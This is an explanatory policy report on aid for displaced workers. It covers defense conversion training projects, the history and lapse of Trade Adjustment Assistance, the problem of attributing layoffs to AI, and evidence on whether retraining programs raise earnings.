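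In Massachusetts, a state agency chose 20 manufacturers with fewer than 500 employees, most of which already had a plan for selling more to civilian customers. Each firm picked its own trainers and had to match the federal grant money. Workers learned to track defects statistically, hold less inventory and solve production problems in teams, and some first took courses in basic shop math. At Barry Controls, the delay on overdue orders fell from three months to a week or less. Eighteen of the 20 firms avoided layoffs during the grant. Of the remaining two, one laid off about 18 people, and a parent company closed the other.

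A Long Island project gave similar training to 13 firms with 50 to 300 employees. Powers and Markusen credit the project, along with Commerce Department aid for finding new markets, with saving 458 jobs and creating 243.

The best-known result came from South Bend, Indiana, where AM General built the Humvee, a light military truck. The company had begun selling the Hummer, a civilian version with a few cosmetic changes. With a $500,000 grant, the local training agency and the United Auto Workers helped AM General and eight of its suppliers reorganize work into teams and retrain staff. AM General had planned to lay off 400 people as military orders fell, but instead moved them to the civilian Hummer line and to a new division that rebuilt Army trucks. Some of the saved jobs therefore still depended on military work, and the truck division paid less per hour than the old line.

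At HR Textron, an aerospace supplier in southern California, the machinists' union ran the project. After the training, workers in one division finished valves on the day the order came in, instead of taking five days. Productivity rose by 20 percent, and the division closed its second shift without laying anyone off. The union-management partnership then collapsed when the managers who had supported it moved to another site.

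A 20 percent rise in productivity allows a division to make the same number of valves with a sixth fewer workers. Training that raises productivity protects jobs only if the company sells more or would otherwise have lost orders to a cheaper competitor.

### Did the training save jobs?

Laura Wolf-Powers, who co-wrote *A Just Transition?*, called these models "proven" in The American Prospect, but the evaluation does not support so strong a claim. According to *Responses to Defense Cutbacks*, by Visher, McCanne and Kogan, researchers visited each project two or three times and interviewed managers, worker representatives and trainers. This was a good way to learn how to run such a project. The researchers found, for example, that training helped most when a company already had a plan for using the new skills, and that firms often struggled to release people from production to attend classes.

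Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how many jobs the projects saved. They looked for firms with committed managers and enough orders to survive the change, so many of the firms might have avoided layoffs without help. Many companies said they would have pursued civilian markets anyway, though more slowly and with less training, while others said they could not have planned the change without the project. On Long Island, Microwave Power Devices cut the defense share of its business from 80 to 20 percent in two years, but most of the change came before the training. A St. Louis firm in another project was growing quickly because it had won more military work.

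The evaluators pointed out that a better test would be whether the firms still employed their workers two or three years later, but the projects did not follow the firms that long.

Alliant Techsystems, a munitions maker near Minneapolis, is the closest available comparison. It accepted training for its machinists but had no interest in civilian markets, and it laid off more than 100 assembly workers. AM General did better, but it had a civilian truck ready to sell and Alliant had no similar product.

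Still, the projects were cheap enough that even a small effect could have justified them. If the South Bend grant saved only 20 of the 400 jobs, it cost the government $25,000 per job saved, compared with the loss of about $115,000 to the worker in the first section's example when her job disappeared. This comparison leaves out AM General's own spending and holds only if the jobs lasted. Saving a job for only one more year would have postponed most of her loss rather than prevented it. Because the projects cost so little, the department could have offered places by lottery to a larger group of suitable firms and followed both the winners and the losers to find out whether the projects saved jobs.

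### Who would buy the new products?

Powers and Markusen blame the disappointing results of technology policy mainly on a lack of customers. Research grants help a company develop a product, but it will hire production workers only when someone places orders. During the Cold War, the government paid for research on semiconductors, computers and communications satellites and then bought many of the first ones. Earlier, the Air Mail Act of 1925 had given young aircraft companies steady business.

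A plan to move aerospace workers into building electric vehicles faltered without such a buyer. In late 1992 the machinists' union lodge in Burbank, California, won a Labor Department grant to train displaced workers for jobs at start-up companies. The union and the head of one start-up found that the skills of aerospace technicians, machinists and operators were a good match for those needed to build prototypes. Mechanics who had made aircraft parts could build chassis, bodies and battery assemblies. But the start-ups were counting on new emissions standards to create demand for their cars. When regulators delayed the standards, the market did not develop, and the companies that were supposed to hire the workers floundered.

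Training had prepared these workers for jobs that depended on a decision by regulators. Powers and Markusen argue that stricter enforcement of clean-air rules, or subsidies for the first buyers, could have created a market for the cars. That is plausible, but one can't tell from this case whether the cars would have sold well enough to employ many people once the subsidies ended.

Some firms took less risk by selling to other parts of government. Connecticut steered small defense suppliers toward highway and space programs, where doing business was similar to what they already knew. A Massachusetts company that had made furniture for the military began selling to prisons and libraries.

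Doing this on a national scale would have required much more public spending. Markusen and Hill wanted the government to support research and early markets in mass transit, renewable energy and waste management, and to invite converting firms to bid for the work. Instead, about 80 percent of the $81 billion saved on defense between 1993 and 1997 went to reducing the federal deficit, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. Supporters of deficit reduction expected it to lower interest rates and encourage private companies to invest and hire. Markusen and Hill doubted that companies expecting weak sales would invest, or that any investment would be made in the United States. The boom later in the decade is evidence for the supporters' view, though it did less to restore displaced workers' pay.

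Public purchasing also has drawbacks. A company that depends on government orders for trains is as exposed to budget cuts as one that depends on orders for helicopters. The orders may also go to firms elsewhere, or to firms that hire new people instead of displaced defense workers, unless the contracts prevent this. And the orders have to be very large to replace a major weapons program. Boeing-Vertol employed 13,000 people in Philadelphia at the height of the Vietnam War, when it was building military helicopters, but its later mass transit project employed 550.

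## Aid by cause of job loss, or aid for everyone

Few contractors converted, so most people who lost defense jobs depended on direct government help. Targeted aid goes only to people who lost their jobs for a named cause, such as military cuts, foreign trade or AI. General aid goes to anyone displaced. A machinist laid off by a missile maker in 1993 could draw on both. Unemployment insurance and the main federal retraining program served displaced workers from every industry, while Congress had just created some benefits for defense workers alone. Thomas and colleagues report that one of these programs gave workers a $5,000 stipend to train as schoolteachers, then reimbursed the schools that hired them for up to $50,000 of their salary.

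### Why single out one group?

Thomas and colleagues thought the most compelling argument for targeting aid at defense workers was the reason they had lost their jobs. The workers had not caused the end of the Cold War, though doing their jobs well may have contributed to it, and they had little warning. The government had chosen to stop buying what they made, so many policymakers felt the government owed them help.

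A worker laid off from a failing carpet mill is no more at fault than a laid-off defense worker, and needs income just as much. The government's responsibility for defense layoffs explains why it owes defense workers something, but not why it owes mill workers less. It is also hard to say which layoffs the government caused, since its decisions about interest rates, taxes and regulation put some people out of work too.

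Supporters of targeting also argued that defense workers stood to lose more than others. Some had spent years working on features with no civilian use, such as stealth technology, or learning the Pentagon's contracting rules. They were also concentrated in a few places. Los Angeles, Orange and Santa Clara counties had 43 percent of California's people but more than two-thirds of its defense contracts.

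Many other displaced workers had problems similar to those of defense workers. In 1988, goods-producing industries employed 24 percent of American workers but accounted for 48 percent of the displaced. Defense workers even had some advantages. Managers and professionals made up 48 percent of the workforce at the large contractors in the Congressional Budget Office survey, compared with 23 percent in manufacturing as a whole.

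Another complaint was that the general retraining program emphasized basic skills and had little to offer engineers. Powers and Markusen report that local offices showed defense workers standard lists of growing occupations and asked them to choose. The Los Angeles list began with retail salesperson, general office clerk and security guard. This is a good reason to give skilled workers better advice, whether they lost jobs in defense or in steel.

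### What the California result settles

The Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Layoffs Lead to Chronic Joblessness* reported that 84 percent of one group of laid-off California aerospace workers had been unemployed for anything from a few weeks to a year. Early evidence like this seemed to show that defense workers were suffering unusual hardship, but the figure included no other workers for comparison.

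Schoeni and Dardia's later comparison, described in the second section, found no appreciable gap. They saw this as a reason to doubt special programs, but Powers and Markusen saw it as a reason to offer all displaced manufacturing workers individual skills assessment and, if needed, long-term training and income support.

The two conclusions are compatible. If defense workers did no worse than other factory workers, they had no greater need, which removes one argument for a special program. But both groups may still have been getting too little help. The large and lasting losses that Jacobson and colleagues measured in Pennsylvania suggest that they were, though they can't show that more training would have been the remedy.

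The government spent so little on retraining private defense workers that special aid is unlikely to explain why they fared about as well as other displaced workers.

The California result also does not refute the argument from responsibility. If the government owes people compensation for harm it caused, it still owes them when others have suffered equal harm from other causes. The federal government accepted such a duty toward its own staff but gave private defense workers nothing comparable. It gave departing soldiers and civilian Pentagon employees priority for other federal jobs and help selling their homes, and it paid employers up to $10,000 to hire and train a displaced veteran.

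### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The longest American trial of targeted aid was for workers hurt by foreign trade, and it began as a political bargain. People who expect to lose from a change may try to block it, and a promise of help may win them over. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), Jacob Leibenluft, a former White House budget official, traces the idea to 1954, when David McDonald, president of the steelworkers' union, sat on a presidential commission. McDonald proposed aid for workers hurt by imports, but the commission rejected it by 16 votes to 1.

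John F. Kennedy took up the proposal as a senator and again as a presidential candidate, which helped him win the labor movement's endorsement. As president he wanted to lower tariffs, and he argued that those hurt by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact." Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962.

Together with unemployment insurance, the new benefits could replace up to 75 percent of a worker's old wage for a year, with another 26 weeks for people in training. But applicants had to prove that a trade agreement had caused imports to rise and that this rise was the major cause of their job loss, and for more than six years no one succeeded.

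| Period | Rules and administration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 to late 1969 | Strict test of cause, strictly applied | None of 26 applications approved |
| Late 1970s | Looser test and a 60-day limit for decisions, from a 1974 law | 65% approved |
| 1980 | Same law | 81% approved, covering nearly 700,000 workers |
| 1981 and 1982 | Harder line on claims under President Reagan, and smaller allowances | Less than 15% approved |
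| Fiscal year 2010 | Service workers eligible for the first time, from a 2009 law | About 280,000 workers certified |

The fall from 81 percent to less than 15 percent took about a year. Imports cannot have stopped displacing American workers that quickly, so most of the change must have come from how officials judged the claims, though the mix of applicants may have changed too. Applications then dropped sharply, and one expert suspected that many workers thought the program no longer existed.

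Under TAA in its later form, a union, a group of workers or a state agency petitioned the Labor Department, and an investigator decided whether trade explained the group's job losses. If the investigator certified the group, each member could apply for help. The main benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*, were training, job-search services and income support during training. The Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Fact Sheet* (2025) gives averages of $13,000 for training and $23,000 for income support. The program also made up part of the difference in pay for some older workers who took lower-paid jobs.

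But certification was slow, and Leibenluft writes that even successful applicants often waited months or years between losing their jobs and receiving any service. Regular unemployment benefits last at most 26 weeks in most states. Someone who waits a year for a decision may already have spent her savings and taken the first job she could find, and by then a training course is worth much less to her.

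The decisions also depended partly on which investigator a petition happened to get. Benjamin Hyman, an economist who studied two decades of records, found that some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry. He used this variation much like a lottery to estimate whether the program helped people, and found substantial gains in earnings. But the variation also shows a weakness in the test, because investigators applying one legal definition to one kind of cause still disagreed about who met it.

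### Whom the program missed

The workers who did get into TAA had mostly suffered real harm. The research firm Mathematica studied people who received aid in the late 1980s and judged the program "well-targeted." Its larger failure was how many people it left out. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million U.S. jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, including those hurt by trade with other countries, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. At 130,000 a year, covering 2 million people would have taken about 15 years.

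Some workers missed out because they or their employers never filed a petition, and others because Congress's eligibility rules excluded them. Service workers could not qualify until 2009, and they lost their eligibility again in July 2021, when the law reverted to older rules. The Department of Labor estimates that this change excluded more than 40,000 people, most of them in services, and about another 23,000 whose employers had moved production to countries without a US free trade agreement, such as China. Workers whose jobs moved to a country with an agreement, such as Mexico, could still qualify on that ground.

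Workers denied TAA had to rely on general programs, which also missed many people. Thomas and colleagues estimate that about three in five displaced workers received unemployment insurance in the 1980s. Some of the rest found new jobs before benefits could begin, but others did not qualify or never applied.

Leibenluft argues that TAA's designers worried so much about helping the wrong people that they failed to reach the right ones. Wrongly denying aid is the worse mistake. An investigator who wrongly blames imports for a layoff still sends money to someone who has lost a job, while one who wrongly rules imports out leaves someone Congress meant to help with nothing. This favors a loose test, but the looser the test, the harder it is to justify refusing everyone else who loses a job.

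### The program since 2022

TAA was quite easy to terminate, although Thomas and colleagues had warned in 1993 that "it is always easier to create a program than to terminate one." Congress had given TAA an expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service, a similar expiry began to take effect in January 2014, but Congress delayed the final phase-out. In 2022 Congress did not act, and the power to certify new workers ended on July 1.

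The program still formally exists, and Congress continues to pay for people who were already receiving benefits (Congressional Research Service, 2025). As of September 2026, the Department of Labor said that it could not decide petitions or accept new ones until further notice. The Trump administration has proposed ending what remains. The TAA Modernization Act, introduced in Congress in March 2026, would revive the program and let a single worker file a petition. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Regulations Removed* reports that the Commerce Department has issued a rule that in September 2028 will remove its regulations for a sister program for firms.

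The cutoff separated people in nearly identical circumstances. Workers the department had certified before July 2022 lost eligibility if their employer had not yet laid them off. This group included about 1,925 people at Electrolux in Tennessee and 1,400 at Fiat Chrysler in Illinois.

Petitions kept arriving anyway. By March 2025 the department held 1,147 of them, covering 192,296 workers, and the law barred it from investigating any. The groups worked for sawmills and car-parts makers but also for Google, Kohl's and Red Lobster. Many might have failed the test, but the list suggests that people who lose their jobs know little about the cause, or care little about it when they need help.

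### Did the promise buy consent?

TAA helped presidents get trade laws through Congress, at least for a time. But by the 1970s, union leaders were calling it "burial insurance," a poor substitute for keeping the jobs.

Research on voters gives the bargain more support. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 presidential election, job losses from foreign competition reduced the incumbent party's vote more than other job losses did. The effect was larger where the government had rejected a greater share of TAA applicants. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc, using 25 years of data, found that there was later less demand for protection from imports in counties with a history of successful TAA petitions, while rejected petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump did slightly worse in 2016 in counties with higher TAA approval rates.

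These studies suggest that aid softens opposition only if people receive it, though none of them assigned aid at random, and counties whose petitions succeed may differ in other ways. A narrow program that rejects many applicants may therefore lose much of the support it was meant to win. The studies don't show whether general aid would have worked as well. Workers might give a politician less credit for a benefit that everyone gets.

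The promise may also harm the workers themselves. Leibenluft argues that having TAA gave policymakers an excuse to avoid measures that might have prevented job losses, such as special safeguards against a sudden rise in Chinese imports.

### Can anyone show that AI took a particular job?

TAA investigators could look for goods crossing a border, but there is no equivalent of customs records to show when software takes over a task from an employee. Most layoffs also have more than one cause.

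Suppose a company employs 100 customer-support agents. Its business shrinks by 10 percent, and new software lets each agent handle 25 percent more customers. It now needs only 72 agents, so it lays off 28. The fall in business alone would have eliminated 10 jobs, so the other 18 can be attributed to AI. But no one can say which 18 people lost their jobs to AI. If the law covers layoffs caused mainly by AI, all 28 workers qualify.

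At a second company of the same size, business shrinks by 20 percent and the software makes each agent only 10 percent faster. The company now needs 73 agents and lays off 27, but only seven of those layoffs are due to AI, so no one qualifies. The workers laid off at the two companies face the same job market and are almost equal in number.

These calculations assume that someone knows all the figures. In practice the employer knows most of them, and it may have reasons to misstate them. In 2025, employers cited AI when they announced layoffs of thousands of workers. According to Legis1's description of a Congressional Research Service analysis, companies may exaggerate AI's role to make cuts look more acceptable, or play it down to avoid alarming their staff or attracting a future tax on AI. Tying benefits to the employer's answer would add new reasons to misreport the cause. A sympathetic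 manager could blame AI to help workers qualify if doing so cost the company nothing, while a company that expected to pay for the benefits would deny AI's role.

Even with data on millions of people, economists disagree about how AI has affected employment. Researchers at Harvard and Stanford found falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues that other economic conditions may explain the decline, because it began immediately after ChatGPT was released, before companies had worked out how to use such tools.

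Hires that never happened are even harder to attribute. A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would make employers report layoffs, new hires and unfilled positions that are "substantially" due to AI, according to the Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*. A company might be able to estimate that, without AI, it would have hired 20 junior analysts. But it could not name the graduates who would have got those jobs, so an aid program would have no one to certify.

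In *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, the research organization GovAI reviews this bill and five others introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. GovAI doubts that employers or officials can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or predict which workers will lose their jobs. The statistics could be improved. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions, and Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center suggested checking businesses' survey answers against their actual hiring and wages.

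Both steps would help the government estimate how many jobs AI is eliminating, which it needs to know to set its budgets. But an official could not decide an individual worker's claim from either one. An estimate for the whole economy can be useful even if it is wrong about many individual companies, because some of the errors cancel out, but that does not help a worker whose claim the government wrongly denies.

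A company and its union can sometimes avoid the problem by negotiating aid themselves. In the 1960s, some unions negotiated "automation funds" to help workers through technological change. At the meatpacker Armour & Company, the fund's leaders learned from early failures to combine retraining with help moving to other towns. But most American workers now have no union to negotiate such a fund.

### General insurance or a program for AI?

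An article in The Argument argues for relying on unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state and pays people whatever cost them their jobs, so the government does not have to predict whom AI will hurt. "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders," the article says. It gives the example of radiologists. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said a decade ago that people should stop training for the job, but demand for radiologists has since grown, so a special subsidy for them would have gone to people who did not need it.

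That prediction would matter a great deal under one proposal for aiding workers without requiring proof of why they lost their jobs. Leibenluft suggests that the government could list high-risk occupations or industries and treat anyone laid off from them as eligible. This would be much faster than investigating each layoff. But someone would have to draw up the list, and workers in every occupation would have an interest in getting theirs included. Waiting to list an occupation until its employment and pay had fallen would be safer, though it would leave out the first people to lose their jobs.

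Still, there is a reasonable argument for giving some workers extra help. If AI reduces demand for an occupation everywhere, an experienced worker may find no employer who will pay for her skills. Leibenluft notes that trade hurt some people and places more than other causes of job loss did, partly because the layoffs were so concentrated. He would therefore raise the minimum help for all displaced workers and add support for those with unusual losses. He also warns against giving a well-paid professional who loses a job to AI far more than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason.

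Cost is the main obstacle to general aid. TAA used to certify about 100,000 workers a year, and giving all of them the average training and income support would have cost about $3.6 billion. According to the survey in the first section, about 1.1 million long-tenured workers a year lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025. The same help for all of them would cost about $40 billion, while spreading $3.6 billion among them would provide only about $3,300 each. Actual costs would be lower because many people would not take up the offer, but a general program would still have to spend much more or give each person much less.

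Aid for everyone could save money by concentrating on the largest losses, without asking what caused them. Officials can observe how long someone held a job, how much it paid and how high local unemployment is. Davis and von Wachter showed that losses rise steeply with unemployment, while the California study found no comparable difference between aerospace workers and other manufacturing workers. The state of the labor market is therefore a better guide to need than whether the job was in defense.

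Who pays for aid is also a separate question from who gets it. Leibenluft suggests taxing those who profit most from AI, and Congress could spend the proceeds on all displaced workers. Congress would need to make sure the money arrived. The 1974 trade law set up a trust fund for TAA that was supposed to grow with imports, but the government never put it into effect.

Unemployment insurance has serious weaknesses of its own. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people waited months for their benefits, and The Argument says the system still needs modernizing. Regular benefits don't compensate workers for lower pay in their next job. And because the program insures people against losing a job, it would help a graduate whom no one hired no more than a revived TAA would.

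## Retraining

Most of a long-serving displaced worker's losses come from lower pay after she returns to work, which unemployment insurance does not cover. Governments usually respond with retraining, a term for services that differ greatly in length, cost and purpose. People who disagree about whether retraining works are often talking about different services.

Job-search help teaches people how to find openings, present their experience and handle interviews, which many have not done for decades. It takes days or weeks and does not train them for a new occupation. Short courses last a few weeks or months and add one skill or license, such as a license to drive heavy trucks. Long occupational training prepares people for a different line of work, such as nursing, and often takes a year or more at a community college, a public two-year college that teaches both trades and academic subjects.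 Employer-linked programs prepare people for jobs in one industry, and employers help design the teaching or, in an apprenticeship, hire the trainee from the start.

### When a course pays for itself

Training pays only if the extra earnings it brings exceed the tuition plus the wages the worker gives up while studying. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005), in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, express this as a formula. In simplified notation, a worker gains from a course if:

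G × [1 − 1/(1 + r)^N] / r > C

G is the yearly gain in earnings, N is the number of years she will keep working, r is the interest rate and C is the full cost, including forgone wages. The part of the formula after G is today's value of one dollar a year for N years.

Suppose two workers, aged 30 and 55, have each lost a $50,000 job and could start another at $40,000 right away. Each is considering a nine-month course that costs $4,000 and would raise her pay by 10 percent, or $4,000 a year, until she retires at 65. Economists find that a year of ordinary schooling raises pay by roughly the same percentage. While studying, each worker would give up $30,000 in wages. The table discounts future gains at 5 percent a year.

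| | Value of higher pay | Tuition | Wages given up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30, job available | $65,500 | $4,000 | $30,000 | $31,500 |
| Age 55, job available | $30,900 | $4,000 | $30,000 | −$3,100 |
| Age 30, no job for nine months | $65,500 | $4,000 | $0 | $61,500 |
| Age 55, no job for nine months | $30,900 | $4,000 | $0 | $26,900 |

If both workers could take a job instead of the course, the younger one needs a raise of about 5 percent to break even, and the older one needs 11 percent. If neither could have found work during those nine months, the course would be a good investment for both. Retraining older workers therefore makes most sense in a slump, if employers are hiring again by the time the course ends.

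The formula also implies that older people who enroll may show large gains, because those who expect small gains don't enroll. Good results among 55-year-old volunteers are therefore weak evidence that other 55-year-olds would benefit if officials pushed them to enroll.

Even a worthwhile course usually recovers only part of a displaced worker's lost pay. Jacobson and colleagues consider a worker whose pay has dropped from $30,000 to $25,000. At the 7 percent return typical of education, raising his pay by $5,000 a year would take an investment of about $70,000. That might cover 20 months of training, with $30,000 in direct costs and $40,000 in lost wages. American programs spend far less. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reports that the main federal program spends $500 million a year on training vouchers for about 200,000 people,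 or $2,500 each. Jacobson and colleagues argue that nobody should be disappointed if a $3,000 course raises earnings by 2 or 3 percent. Such a course may be worth the money, but someone who has lost a fifth of her pay would still be almost as badly off as before.

### What defense workers were offered

Displaced defense workers mostly used the general program for laid-off workers under the Job Training Partnership Act, the main federal training law of the time. Congress required the agencies running the program to spend at least half of its money on retraining. Visher and colleagues report that in 1991 Congress also set aside $150 million to retrain people who had lost jobs because of defense cuts and help them find new ones.

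Participants typically trained for only 9 to 12 weeks, according to Powers and Markusen, who cite Kodrzycki's New England study. Most had to live on unemployment insurance while they studied, and it ran out after 26 weeks. Someone who spent the first two months looking for work had about four months of benefits left, which would not cover an academic year. Kodrzycki judged that training people for jobs that paid as well as their old ones would have cost considerably more per person than the program had.

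Local offices could spend little on counseling, and many handed out the generic lists of growing occupations described in the previous section instead of working out what a machinist or engineer already knew. Yet defense workers probably needed individual assessment more than most. Many had learned their trade on the job, as Visher and colleagues point out, and had no certificate to show another employer.

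Some places did better. Near Hartford, Connecticut, the machinists' union thought the state's service was substandard and persuaded the Labor Department to pay for centers at the sites of United Technologies, an aerospace company. The union helped oversee $14 million in retraining money for the company's laid-off workers. At each center, they could apply for benefits, have their skills assessed and get referrals to suitable courses. In Los Angeles, 16 local agencies formed a consortium in 1995 so that aerospace workers could choose from a larger set of well-rated courses.

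The most instructive retraining project was in southeastern Connecticut, for people laid off by the submarine builder Electric Boat. Local officials had first tried to revive the area through tourism, but tourism jobs paid much less than the shipyard and made little use of its workers' skills. The retraining project grew out of a campaign by peace activists to convert the regional economy to civilian work. The local training agency ran the project with the shipyard's production unions and a nonprofit institute, using a Labor Department grant.

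The project's staff began by looking at job vacancies and learned that many Connecticut firms were short of skilled manufacturing and trade workers, largely because older employees were retiring. Staff and laid-off workers then reviewed the skills used in the shipyard, described them in terms other employers would recognize, and looked for jobs a worker could do after a brief course or a new certification. Many shipyard workers were well suited to the building trades, and the project worked with the state to certify them. Others took short courses in computer-controlled machining or fiber-optic installation, which built on the metalworking and electrical skills they already had.

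This approach makes economic sense because it keeps training short, and therefore forgone wages low, while preserving skills that a new employer might otherwise ignore. But Powers and Markusen support it only with a description of how it worked, and do not compare participants with similar workers who did not take part. Matching also cannot create vacancies, and so many of the county's factory jobs had disappeared that even perfect matching might have left many people without a comparable job.

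Most training agencies had no influence over the number of suitable jobs, and the officials who did often took no interest in displaced workers. One economic development official in New Jersey told researchers, "Anything to do with laid off workers we don't get involved with."

### Testing services by lottery

The best early evidence on what such services achieve comes from a Texas experiment that assigned 2,192 displaced workers by lottery in 1984 and 1985 (Bloom 1990, *Back to Work*). About two-thirds could use the program, and the rest formed the control group. Five sites had planned to take part, but one dropped out amid disagreements over random assignment and another because new funding would have given the control group equivalent services.

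The two programs in El Paso served mainly low-paid Hispanic workers laid off from clothing and food-processing plants. Both programs provided job-search help to everyone and further training to some. The Houston program served mostly well-paid, well-educated men, many of them from the petrochemical industry.

| Participants | Gain in first-year earnings | Average cost of the program |
|---|---|---|
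| El Paso women | $1,148 | $725 to $1,099 |
| El Paso men | $770 | $725 to $1,099 |
| Houston men | $547 | $2,981 to $3,381 with training; $1,460 to $2,072 without |

The women's earnings were 34 percent higher than they would have been without the program, and a year after the lottery they were still earning 19 percent more per week. Their gain exceeded the cost of the program within a year. The men got back to work somewhat sooner, but their gains over the whole year were small enough to be due to chance, and by the end of the year they earned no more than the control group. In El Paso the men's program roughly broke even once Bloom counted the savings in unemployment benefits, but in Houston it cost far more than it returned.

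Houston also tested training directly. One group of applicants was offered only job-search help, and another was offered job-search help followed by occupational training. The training had no measurable added benefit. But the college that provided it taught mainly blue-collar trades, and most of the participants had held white-collar jobs. The result is therefore good evidence against training laid-off chemical engineers in blue-collar trades, but weaker evidence against training in general.

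Bloom raises the possibility that participants took jobs that other applicants would otherwise have got, a problem that affects every program of this kind. If so, part of their gain came at the expense of those applicants, and a comparison with the control group overstates the benefit to society.

*Does Training Work for Displaced Workers?* (Leigh 1990) reviewed nine programs, including those in Texas, and concluded that job-search help clearly improved employment and earnings and should be the core of any aid package. It found no clear evidence that classroom or on-the-job training had a significant effect. But job-search help mainly shortens unemployment, so it can be the best value for money and still be inadequate as a remedy.

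An earlier program had more encouraging results. The economist Orley Ashenfelter studied people who entered federal classroom training in 1964, when the program still aimed to help workers displaced by new technology. Jacobson and colleagues report his estimates that, in the second year after training, earnings were 4 percent higher for white men, 12 percent for minority men, 18 percent for white women and 29 percent for minority women. The men's gains shrank considerably in later years, while the women's lasted at least five years. Ashenfelter's comparison was not randomized, so some of the difference may reflect who signed up.

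Decades later, the research firm Mathematica led a much larger randomized trial of services under the Workforce Investment Act, which had replaced the Job Training Partnership Act. People who came to job centers in 28 areas between 2011 and 2013 received one of three offers. The first group could use self-service information and basic help, the second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and the third could get training money as well. Over the following 30 months, one-to-one help raised earnings, but the offer of training money did not raise them further. Many people in the first two groups found courses and paid for them in other ways, so the trial tested the effect of offering this money more than the effect of taking a course. Thirty months is also a short time to recover the wages lost during a long course.

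### Why the field of study matters

Community colleges offer longer courses than most government programs. *Should We Teach Old Dogs New Tricks?* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2003) matches 14 years of earnings records with transcripts from 25 colleges in Washington State. It covers about 65,000 people who lost jobs in the early 1990s after at least three years with the same employer. About 15 percent of them completed a college course around the time of the layoff.

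According to the same economists' 2011 paper, those who did so earned an average of $1,390 (4.4 percent) more a year for roughly half a year of study. The gain took a couple of years to appear and was much smaller than the average loss from displacement, $8,500 a year.

The average combines subjects with very different returns. A year of technical vocational courses, health care, or academic math and science raised men's earnings by about 12 percent, and women's by more. A year of other courses raised earnings by about 4 percent. For a forty-year-old, Jacobson and colleagues value the lifetime gain at about $60,000 for the technical courses and $20,000 for the others. If the 30-year-old in the example above had a job waiting, the course would cost her $34,000, but a 4 percent raise would be worth only $26,200.

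Differences among the students probably explain some of the gap between subjects. Those who took technical courses tended to be better educated and to have earned more before the layoff. Someone who struggled with high-school math would not necessarily gain 12 percent by enrolling in engineering, and might never finish. For people who can't complete a high-return course, the three economists think some other strategy, including doing nothing, would probably be better.

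The gains also depended on location. In the Seattle area they reached about $2,100 a year for women and $1,400 for men in the long run, but elsewhere in the state they remained negative. Workers in Seattle tended to choose more profitable subjects, though even the less profitable ones raised earnings modestly there. Outside Seattle, too few employers may have needed the new skills, in which case trainees would have had to move to benefit.

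Retraining paid off about as well for older workers as for younger ones. Among those aged 35 or over, a year of college raised long-term earnings by about 8 percent for men and 10 percent for women. The published version, *The impact of community college retraining on older displaced workers*, puts the men's gain at 7 percent. The return to society depends heavily on the wages students gave up to attend. If they would have been out of work anyway, the investment earned about 11 percent a year. Under the paper's estimates of those lost wages, the yearly return could fall to about 4 percent for older women and below 2 percent for older men.

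None of these estimates comes from random assignment. The economists tested their method by applying it to earnings from before students enrolled, when any apparent effect of college could only reflect differences between the people being compared. The test suggested that the method was imperfect, but they judged it no more likely to overstate the gains than to understate them.

Fewer than a quarter of those who attended college completed a full year, which is puzzling if technical courses paid so well. They may have lacked information, but general advertising does not seem to help much. In a separate randomized trial in 1996, officials mailed information about education to employed people, and enrollment did not rise.

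Cost is a more convincing reason. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that two years of study would cost a forty-year-old without children about $73,600 if she stayed out of work throughout. The cost would fall to about $10,700 if she went back to full-time work after the first semester and finished her studies while employed. They calculate that high-return courses taken this way would return 7 to 12 percent a year to society, as much as young people's education does. This schedule would mean combining classes with a full-time job for about three years, which many parents could not manage.

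Public programs have tended to encourage the opposite. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), for instance, linked extended income support to training. The three economists point out that this gave some people a reason to enroll in a low-value course to keep their benefits, and penalized others for taking a job before they had finished a useful course.

### Two studies of TAA

The two main modern studies of TAA reach opposite conclusions. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), by Mathematica and a partner firm, compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance but not joined the program. Four years later, the participants were still earning less than the comparison group.

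Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used the differences in leniency between TAA investigators described in the previous section. He found that workers whose petitions were approved earned about $50,000 more over ten years than they would have if the petitions had been denied. That is more than the average of $36,000 TAA spent on a trainee's course and income support. But the yearly advantage shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year.

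Longer follow-up alone can't explain the disagreement. The gains in Hyman's study faded with time, so a study that stopped after four years should have found some of the larger early gains.

The choice of comparison group is a more likely explanation. People who can quickly find a decent job have little reason to enter a long course, so those who enroll may have worse prospects than others with the same age, schooling and former pay. The Mathematica study could match people only on characteristics in its data. If participants already had poorer prospects in other ways, TAA would look harmful even if it helped them. Hyman avoided this problem by comparing whole groups of workers whose petitions had gone to different investigators, whether or not each person later enrolled.

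The studies also cover different people and periods. Mathematica followed workers who lost their jobs in the mid-2000s, many of whom would have finished training around the 2008 recession. Hyman's data span two decades. His method measures the effect on workers with borderline claims, which some investigators would approve and others would deny. The effect may have been smaller for workers whose claims any investigator would have approved.

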